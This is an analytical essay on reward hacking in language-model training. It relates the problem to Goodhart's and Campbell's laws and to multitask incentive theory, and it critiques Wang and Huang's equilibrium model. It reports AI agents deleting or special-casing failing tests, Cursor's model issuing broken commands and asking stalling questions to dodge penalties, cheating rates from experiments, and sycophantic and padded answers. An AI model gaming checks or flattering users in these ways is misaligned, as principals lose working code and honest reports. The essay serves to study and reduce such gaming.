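# Reward hacking as an equilibrium: proxy gaming, tool access and the threshold for corrupting the measure

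## Reward hacking and two laws about measurement

In reward hacking, an AI system raises the score that its developers use to train or judge it without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. A chatbot may flatter its users because flattered users give better ratings. A coding program may delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault that the test detects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, treats reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation as synonyms for reward hacking or closely related terms. Economists and social scientists described the same problem in central banks, schools and police forces in the 1970s.

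### Training on a score

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in text and produces more text. Once it has learned to continue text from books, websites and code, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a task, some procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The cycle then repeats many thousands of times. The algorithm has only the number to go on. Training therefore reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward and violates its intent just as it would reinforce a real solution, as Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?*

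When quality is a matter of judgement, developers usually take the number from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which people pick the better of two answers, and the reward model learns from many such choices to give any answer a single number. Developers then train the language model to increase that number, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

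The most common kind of reward model, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made. The scores therefore reflect the raters' habits as well as their judgement. Wang and colleagues note that if raters tended to approve of neat formatting or an authoritative tone, the language model can earn reward for those features.

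Some developers replace the human raters with another AI model, whose blind spots affect the score. For mathematics and programming, they often use a program to check the result instead of a judge. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops the Chinese company Alibaba's models, explains how it builds such checks. It takes a past correction to a public software project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the software to its faulty state. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. A model earns the reward if it makes the tests pass. No person has to look at the work, so developers can use the method on a very large scale.

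### A coding agent and its tests

A language model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when developers place it inside a harness, ordinary software that turns the text into actions. In the loop Gui describes, the harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. Otherwise, the harness returns the reply as the final answer.

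Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix its billing program, which charges Japanese customers a hundred times too much because it assumes that every currency has cents. The agent can read and run the company's twenty tests, and its score is the share of them that pass. The company also wants a fix that opens no security hole, code that the next programmer can understand and change, and a final report that is honest about what the agent did and left undone. The tests don't check any of these.

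The company is the principal, the person or organisation whose aims the agent should serve. True quality is the work's overall value to the principal, taking correctness, security, maintainability and honest reporting together. The share of tests passed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true quality.

A proxy loses information. Suppose one agent finds the wrong assumption about cents and corrects it, while another adds lines that recognise the twenty test invoices and print the expected totals. Both score twenty out of twenty. The Qwen Team writes that unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) "cover only a thin layer of intent". The tests can be wrong even within that layer. Some of the flawed training tasks the team describes had tests that checked functions unrelated to the task, and others had tests that required the original programmer's typing errors.

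Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve true quality, or that harm it. The agent that memorises the test invoices does this, and so does one that deletes tests. A milder case is an agent that repairs the fault properly, then spends all its remaining effort on one awkward test and none on security. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, counts such neglect of unmeasured quality as reward hacking, along with exploiting tests and manipulating the machine that runs them. It also warns against pooling these into one rate, which matters when a headline gives a single percentage.

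Falling quality under a rising score is the plainest symptom. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) writes it as a pair of inequalities. If Ĵ(t) is the proxy score after t steps of training and J(t) is the true performance, the telltale event is

Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t+1) < J(t)

The paper does not offer this as a complete definition, because an exploit may be present from the beginning, or may raise the proxy without changing quality. A program that memorises the test invoices gets full marks but still overcharges every Japanese customer who is not in the tests.

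Current models behave like this, but at very different rates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's submission. That instruction nearly invites cheating, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use, but the setup matches the billing company's situation fairly well. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan published a comparison covering 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the cheating rates from that comparison as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

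### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as its specialist in monetary theory. The Bank asked him to find out whether the amount of money people hold is predictably related to incomes and interest rates. In British data up to 1970, it seemed to be. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it steer the quantity of money through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred. Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the new regime itself, under which banks competed for deposits by offering far more attractive interest rates. Similar relations were failing in most developed countries. In the memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls being intrigued that the worst breakdown almost always occurred in the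 definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. In its standard wording, a statistical regularity that someone has observed "will tend to collapse" once people lean on it to control something. In other words, two quantities that move together tend to stop doing so when someone uses one to steer the other.

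The version that most people know came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, with examination performance in mind, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* places the sentence on page 308. Her wording leaves out the statistics and applies to almost any target, which helped the law spread but also made it less precise. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain of ambiguous terminology and build on a list of at least four mechanisms that share the name.

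In the billing company's case, the regularity is that programs that pass the tests tend to be correct. This holds well enough for programs written by people who were only trying to fix the fault. But training on test results searches among all the programs that pass, including those that pass for reasons other than being correct.

Goodhart was right to include the word "tend" in his sentence. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where the experimenter knows both the true reward and the proxy. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies nearer to or further from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. The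 true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure comes from random proxies in toy worlds, so it can't be used as a rate for language models, but it does show that the law doesn't hold for every imperfect measure.

### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from studying social programmes. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), which was already circulating by 1976, refers to "pessimistic laws". The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to falsify it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track.

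Campbell's example from policing shows both. Some American jurisdictions judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. This corrupts the indicator but may leave policing itself much the same. Worse, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that the clearance rate also affected sentencing. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the books, because each confession raised the rate. Skolnick believed that some of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

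A school experiment in Texarkana is a closer parallel to the coding agent. Outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions in the final test, and defended this by pointing out that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost this value when the scores became the goal.

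Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, although it had few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. On this view, the stakes attached to a number are a better guide to its reliability than the precautions around it.

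Both halves of Campbell's law apply to the billing program. An agent that deletes failing tests corrupts the indicator, so the company can no longer learn anything from a perfect score. An agent that fills the program with special cases for test invoices also damages the work, because the code becomes harder to maintain than it was before the repair. Goodhart's law covers the lost information, and Campbell's adds the damage to the work.

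### Bug and equilibrium

A bug is a mistake in a particular place. Suppose the company's scoring script counts a skipped test as a pass, so an agent can skip all twenty and get full marks. Once someone corrects the faulty line, agents can no longer use the trick.

An equilibrium is a state that no optimiser in it gains by leaving. Suppose the billing agent has ten hours, each hour on the tests adds five points to its score, each hour on security adds none, and training favours whatever scores best. Moving an hour from security to the tests therefore always adds five points, so the only equilibrium is to spend all ten hours on the tests. If the company hires someone to close this month's security holes, the agent will still spend all its hours on the tests next month, because the points haven't changed. To change the plan for good, the company has to change what earns points, or change the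 agent so that something besides points guides it. The agent need not intend any of this, because training selects the plan that scores best.

Real cases are harder to sort. The software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer partly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two hacks. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor then began to count broken commands as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and the model learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward again. Its engineers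 write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Yet both repairs worked by changing the incentive, as the equilibrium view would also recommend.

The Qwen Team takes the other side, calling reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched", but its own patches greatly reduced it. The team added an AI judge to remove badly specified tasks and a monitor to check how the agent works as well as what it delivers. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, the share of tasks that the model solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team still expects to keep rebuilding the checks as models improve. A low rate of hacking today is therefore compatible with either view. The two views differ over what happens if developers keep training against a repaired evaluation without updating it.

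### The claims in dispute

Wang and Huang (2026) make the most developed case for the equilibrium view in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapting a model from the economics of incentives. They claim to prove that if an evaluation covers only part of what the principal values, any agent optimised under it will put too little effort into the rest, and that reward hacking is therefore "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Wang and colleagues at Fudan and the Qwen Team hold much the same view on less formal grounds.

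Wang and Huang also claim to prove that the problem worsens without limit as agents gain tools, because the number of ways tools can interact grows faster than the number developers can check. They quote Junyang Lin, the former head of the Qwen team, who wrote in March 2026 that once a model has real access to tools, "reward hacking becomes much more dangerous".

Their remaining claim, which they call a conjecture, is that above some threshold of capability an agent does better by spending part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. They call gaming within an intact evaluation the Goodhart regime and the state beyond the threshold the Campbell regime. The second name refers only to the half of Campbell's law about the corruption of the indicator.

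## What economics says about paying for measured work

Wang and Huang took their model from labour economics, where the agent is a person who works for pay. An employer wants good work but cannot watch all of it, so it ties pay to something it can count. In 1975, Steven Kerr described the usual result in the title of an article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001) recounts some later cases in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. Heinz gave its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and the managers produced a steady rise by shifting the dates of shipments, at some cost to the firm. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs, and they misled customers into buying unnecessary repairs.

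Gibbons admits that the older theory of incentives could not describe the problem in Kerr's title. In that theory, the agent has one task, and the employer can measure everything it cares about, although luck also affects the results. The agent therefore cannot work hard at the wrong thing. Higher pay for results makes the agent work harder, but it also exposes the agent's income to luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that. The best contract balances the extra effort against the cost of that compensation.

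### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who has several tasks. One example is the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage, expecting teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills in standardised tests.

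In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. This is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school and has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂) to the teacher. The tests measure only basic skills, with a random error of variance σ². Pay is a salary plus an incentive, α, for each point of measured performance. The teacher chooses the effort that gives the highest pay after subtracting the personal cost and an allowance for risk, ½rα²σ², where r is the teacher's aversion to risk. The salary does not affect this choice, since it is the same whatever the teacher does. The best α makes B − C − ½rα²σ² as large as possible, given how the teacher will respond. If both tasks get some effort, it is

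α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is the rate at which one task gets more burdensome as the teacher does more of the other.

The teacher gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking skills for each extra unit on basic skills. Nobody pays for thinking skills, so the teacher works on them only until more effort would become a burden, and extra work on basic skills brings that point sooner. The numerator is the direct gain from more effort on basic skills minus the resulting loss in thinking skills. The denominator lowers the incentive further if the teacher dislikes risk and the test is noisy. This reduction is greater when effort responds less to pay, because the term in brackets is then larger.

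Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit of effort, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are also 1, and the test has no error. The formula then becomes α = 1 − C₁₂. If the tasks do not interfere with each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the school should pay the full value, 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, it should pay half, and if C₁₂ is 0.9, a tenth. If the tasks help each other, so that C₁₂ is −0.5, the best incentive is 1.5, which is more than basic skills are worth on their own. If thinking skills are worth 3 and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best incentive is −0.5, which means fining teachers for good scores. Teachers could avoid the fine by deliberately lowering scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that where agents can do this freely, the best incentive can be zero, even for a desirable task with a perfectly reliable measure.

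The result is strongest when the agent cares only about total effort, so that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. Any bonus on one task, however small, then draws all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. A bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to neglect these entirely, which would make the job worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The fixed wage is best even if the contractor is not averse to risk.

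The proof works only if the contractor would do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit. They say this assumption makes little difference in models with one task but can matter a great deal in models with several.

### The principal also chooses

In the billing example, the company had fixed the points and only the agent responded to them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal chooses the incentive, knowing that the agent will shift effort towards whatever pays. The equilibrium is therefore a contract that already allows for gaming. Some neglect of the unmeasured task may remain, but the principal has weakened the incentive to the point where weakening it further would lose more than it gained. (Wang and Huang take the reward weights as given and study the agent's response.)

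Employers can also change the job. An office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule that limits them to 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such restrictions should be tighter where performance is harder to measure, and they use this to explain why bureaucracies have rigid rules. They also recommend splitting the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

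Their evidence is indirect. In American fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. In the theory, this is because franchisees own the business and bear the loss if they neglect its long-term value. Salaried managers don't bear that loss, so the chain avoids bonuses on sales that could tempt them to neglect it. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives. Both patterns fit the theory but could have other explanations. Strong incentives do work for some jobs. Gibbons cites a company that installed car windscreens, where output rose after workers moved from salaries to payment per piece, but few jobs are so narrow and easy to check.

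Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, give the principal a similar choice in AI testing. The principal publishes a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and the agent is a company that trains a model to do well on it. They prove that if the principal doesn't know every task that matters, no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best outcome for society. Drawing the test at random from a private pool works better, because the company then does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. But each round of results reveals some of the pool. Their upper limit on the resulting loss grows in proportion to m/(m + F), where m is the number of test tasks the company has seen and F is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten revealed each round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds.

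### The angle between measure and value

How weak an incentive should be depends on how bad the measure is. George Baker published a model of distorted measures in 1992. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes any performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons sets out a simple version with two tasks.

Call the agent's efforts a₁ and a₂. The true value of the work is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measured performance is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, each with some added noise. The agent receives a bonus b for each measured point, has a personal cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂², and does not mind risk. The agent's best efforts are then bg₁ and bg₂. They depend on the bonus and on the measure, and the true values f₁ and f₂ do not enter. The bonus that makes value minus cost as large as possible is

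b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

If (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) are drawn as arrows in the plane, |f| and |g| are their lengths and θ is the angle between them. The cosine of θ is (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f||g|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Substituting b* into value minus cost gives ½|f|² cos²θ. A principal who could control the effort directly would get ½|f|², so cos²θ is the share of the attainable surplus that a measure can deliver.

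Suppose the billing company hires a human programmer. A unit of effort is worth 3 on the currency fault and 4 on security, so |f| is 5 and the best possible surplus is 12.5. The table compares four measures, all of length 5, so the best bonus for each equals its cosine.

| Points per unit of effort (fault, security) | Cosine and best bonus | Surplus at the best bonus | Surplus at a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
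| 3, 4 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4, 3 | 0.96 | 11.52 | 11.5 |
| 5, 0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4, −3 | 0 | 0 | −12.5 |

Swapping the two weights, as in the second row, reduces the surplus by only 8%. In the third row, the test suite doesn't check security. With a bonus of 1, the programmer puts 5 units into the fault, where 3 would be best, and none into security. Cutting the bonus to 0.6 removes the excess, but the programmer still does no security work. Gibbons notes that this version leaves out competition between tasks for the agent's attention. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a lower bonus helps the neglected task because of that competition. In the last row, security checks slow the program down and make tests fail. A programmer on a bonus would remove the checks, so the company should pay no bonus.

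A performance measure should be judged by which actions it rewards. According to Gibbons, Baker used this model to correct the belief that a measure is good if it correlates with true value. A company's earnings and share price may move together because the same business cycle affects both, but a manager paid on earnings can still neglect work that pays off later.

### From contracts to reward functions

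Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this thinking to AI. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts leave gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting and enforcement cost money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for parallel reasons: designers cannot foresee everything, their time is expensive, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn from. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

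One of their suggestions comes directly from the multitask model. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for speed, but not for accommodating other drivers, so it may be better to reward speed less than they could, or to leave out an easily measured goal altogether. Another suggestion adapts the economists' idea of selling the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of the work. A system that labels photographs for a social network might earn reward for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad press, as well as for correct labels. This measure would be broader, but it would still not match the designers' goal exactly.

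Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is that law and custom fill the gaps in every employment contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. A robot with the same written reward would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let AI systems draw on such outside norms.

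### Where the comparison with employees fails

The Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, treats control over an agent as imperfect because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands" (quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system and its designer can have a conflict much like the one between employer and employee, even if the system has no interests of its own. The system takes the goal its designer stated, and the conflict arises when that differs from the goal the designer meant.

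Neglect of the other task is a reason for weak incentives even when the agent is not risk-averse. Setting r to zero in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula makes the denominator 1, so noise no longer justifies weak incentives, but the numerator is unchanged. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a model of long-lived AI assistants, assumes agents without risk aversion and expects that adding it would not change the qualitative results. Some AI agents may still treat risk differently from their principals. In an example from *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an assistant's task ends if the user gives up on it. The assistant bears no consequences after that point, though the user may, so over a short horizon it picks an action that could harm the user.

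Wages and the option to quit matter more. An employer must offer a worker at least as much as the next job would, including compensation for effort and risk. A trained model receives no wage and cannot leave. Reward points cost the developer nothing, so keeping them low saves no money. A fixed salary also has no counterpart in training, because adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

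The larger difference between a teacher and a model is in what competes with the reward. A teacher weighs the bonus against tiredness and perhaps against caring about the students, so a smaller bonus changes what the teacher does. If a model is trained only on the score, dividing every reward by ten doesn't change which plan scores highest. A fixed wage would mean giving every answer the same score, which would leave training nothing to learn from. Weak incentives therefore work only if the agent also cares about something that competes with the reward. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes that it does. The AI agent in its model values the firm's real performance as well as a proxy score, and has limited capacity to divide between them.

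Developers often pull a model back towards its original behaviour by penalising drift, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes as a widely adopted defence against reward hacking. Under the standard form, the KL penalty, the optimal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model cheats in one answer in a thousand, and cheating earns one point more than honest work. The trained model then cheats in about 0.3% of its answers when τ is 1, and in about 96% when τ is 0.1. Like a weak incentive, a heavy penalty limits cheating but also holds back honest improvement.

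Experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) support the comparison. Without such restraint, training against a reward model mostly gave a modest improvement over the starting model. With a tuned KL penalty, the largest of three small models rose from 26.3% to 52.8% on the paper's test. Another experiment trained a model to solve school mathematics problems with a reward that included points for formatting. Without restraint, the model focused too much on formatting and its accuracy suffered, much as opponents of test-based pay would have predicted. Gradient regularization discourages solutions where small changes to the weights would have large effects. It did better than the KL penalty in most comparisons with a reward model.

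Restrictions on the job carry over to AI agents more easily than pay does. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that a principal can control an AI agent's access to tools, communication channels and computing power by technical means. It adds that similar controls exist for people and need no separate theory. An employer who cannot measure a salesperson's work can forbid side jobs but then has to enforce the rule, whereas the billing company can just withhold its coding agent's permission to edit the tests.

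## The argument that reward hacking is an equilibrium

Wang and Huang model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among the things the principal values. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, whom they do not cite, they use a single number for how strongly the score influences the agent's behavior, and they offer an index meant to predict which kinds of quality will suffer.

### The axioms

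The main result rests on four axioms, which Wang and Huang call "undeniable". (A fifth, about tools, matters only for a later result.)

1. Quality has many dimensions. In the simplest version, true quality is the weighted sum W = w₁q₁ + … + w_N q_N. Here qᵢ is how good the work is on dimension i, and wᵢ is what one more unit of it is worth to the principal.
2. Evaluation is finite. It covers K dimensions, and K is smaller than N. The score R adds up rᵢqᵢ over the covered dimensions, where rᵢ is the reward for one more unit. The other dimensions earn nothing.
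3. Optimisation works, in the sense that training makes the agent respond to the evaluation. The agent behaves as if it were maximising λR + (1 − λ)W. The alignment gap λ is 1 for an agent that follows only the score and 0 for one that follows only the principal's aims.
4. Resources are limited. The agent has a total effort B to spend. Effort eᵢ on a dimension produces quality g(eᵢ), with diminishing returns.

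Collecting the terms in the third axiom gives each dimension an effective weight, vᵢ, which is what a unit of quality is worth to the agent:

- vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the dimension
- vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

As long as λ is below 1, the agent still gives some weight to unscored work, but only to the extent that it has absorbed the principal's aims. The axioms don't depend on how the developers trained the agent, so Wang and Huang apply the result to every training method that makes a model respond to an evaluation.

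### Why unscored work loses effort

Under Proposition 1, the agent puts less effort into every uncovered dimension than in the first best, the division of effort the principal would choose.

The proof begins with the agent's best plan. If moving a little effort from one dimension to another would help, the plan wasn't the best one. The gain from a little more effort must therefore be the same everywhere. On dimension i that gain is vᵢg′(eᵢ), where g′ is the extra quality from a little more effort. Call the common value μ. It is the budget multiplier, the amount that one more unit of budget would add to the agent's objective. The principal's ideal plan satisfies the same condition with the true weights, so wᵢg′(eᵢᶠᴮ) equals another constant, μᶠᴮ. Dividing one condition by the other gives

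g′(eᵢ) / g′(eᵢᶠᴮ) = (μ / μᶠᴮ) / (vᵢ / wᵢ)

Returns diminish, so g′ falls as effort rises. A dimension therefore gets too little effort when its ratio vᵢ/wᵢ is below μ/μᶠᴮ, and too much when the ratio is above it. Both plans have the same effort budget, so effort can't be too low in every dimension or too high in every dimension.

The ratio vᵢ/wᵢ is 1 − λ for an uncovered dimension and 1 − λ + λrᵢ/wᵢ for a covered one. The second value is higher if the reward weight is positive. Because the ratios differ, some dimensions lose effort and others gain it. The uncovered dimensions have the lowest ratio, so they must be among those that lose effort.

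The proof is sound when the weights are positive and effort helps only one dimension at a time. Wang and Huang accept that real dimensions overlap; for example, careful reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence. They argue that a neglected dimension then benefits from work on the others, which reduces the neglect but doesn't end it.

### An example with three qualities

Wang and Huang leave the production function g general, but the problem has an exact solution when g(e) = 2√e. Quality then rises with effort at the rate 1/√e, so the agent's condition becomes vᵢ/√eᵢ = μ, or eᵢ = vᵢ²/μ². Each dimension's share of the effort is its squared effective weight divided by the sum of the squared weights across all dimensions.

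True quality also takes a simple form. Substituting these efforts into W gives 2√B (w·v)/|v|, where w·v is the sum of the products wᵢvᵢ and |v| is the length of v. The first best is 2√B |w|. The share of first-best value that the agent attains is therefore

(w·v) / (|w||v|) = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the true weights and the effective weights. Baker's measure of a distorted incentive was the same kind of angle.

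Suppose the billing company values correctness, speed and security equally, so each has a true weight of 1. Its tests now measure speed as well as correctness, each with a reward weight of 1, and ignore security. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 2.25, of which security contributes 0.25, so security gets 11% of the effort instead of the third the company would have given it. The cosine between the true and effective weights is 2.5 / (√3 × 1.5), or 0.96.

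| Alignment gap λ | Share of effort on security | Share of first-best value attained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 1 | 0% | 82% |

Security nearly disappears from the agent's work well before the company loses much overall, because the agent spends the saved effort on two other things the company wants. The company loses more when the neglected quality matters more. If security is worth 3 and λ is 0.9, the agent gives it 4% of the effort instead of 82%, and the company gets 60% of the first best.

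A weighted sum lets high quality in one respect make up for low quality in another. But a billing program with a serious security hole may be worth nothing, however fast and correct it is. Wang and Huang allow for other forms by replacing each weight with a slope, the rate at which W or R changes with quality at the point where the agent ends up.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio in the proof, Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ, the distortion index, and propose using it to find weak points before a model goes into use. Developers would list the dimensions of quality and estimate the true weights by asking experts or users. They would then measure the reward weights from the reward model, which they can examine in a way that an employer cannot examine a worker's sense of what earns praise. They could do this from the model's gradients or by altering answers and watching the score change. A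 high D would indicate too much effort on a dimension, and a low D too little.

On this account, sycophancy, the habit of putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy, has a high D because agreement earns more reward than it is worth. Suppose accuracy has a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of 0.8, while agreeableness has a true weight of 0.2 and a reward weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, D is 0.9 for accuracy and 3 for agreeableness. The share of effort that goes to agreeableness rises from about 4% in the first best to 31%.

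There is good evidence that agreement earns extra reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

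Padding fits the same pattern. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the choices of reward models, AI judges and people on 100 pairs of answers for each feature. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, although the rewriting had only added words. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and a strong reward model's choices averaged +0.36, while the correlation with human choices averaged −0.12.

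That negative figure is a problem for the index, which works only for qualities the principal values at least a little. If people slightly dislike padding, its true weight is below zero. With a true weight of −0.1, a reward weight of 1 and λ at 0.5, the agent's effective weight is 0.45, so the agent pads. But D is −4.5, so ranking by D would make padding look like the most neglected quality.

Not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. DeBERTa picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the opposite bias, at 56.2% and 81.2%. The index can fit both biases, but only after someone has measured the particular reward model, and it does not explain why so many models pad their answers.

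### The wrong dividing line

According to Corollary 1, the agent overinvests in a dimension with D above 1 and underinvests in one with D below 1. This does not follow from the proof, and a small example contradicts it.

The example again has three equally valued dimensions, with λ at 0.5. The evaluation gives the first a reward weight of 1.2 and the second a weight of 5, and ignores the third. The effective weights are 1.1, 3 and 0.5, which are also the values of D because the true weights are all 1. Their squares are 1.21, 9 and 0.25, which add up to 10.46. Since the first dimension has a D of 1.1, Corollary 1 predicts that it gets too much effort. But it gets only 1.21/10.46, or 12%, far below its first-best share of one third, because the second dimension gets 86%.

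The correct dividing line is the ratio of the two budget multipliers, μ/μᶠᴮ, as in the proof. With this production function, the ratio equals |v|/|w|. Here that is √(10.46/3), or 1.87, so a D of 1.1 is well below it. In the earlier example with λ at 0.5, the line is at 0.87, and correctness, with a D of 1, got 44% of the effort, more than its one-third share. Because the budget is fixed, an agent neglects anything that is rewarded less than the alternatives, even if it is rewarded more than it is worth.

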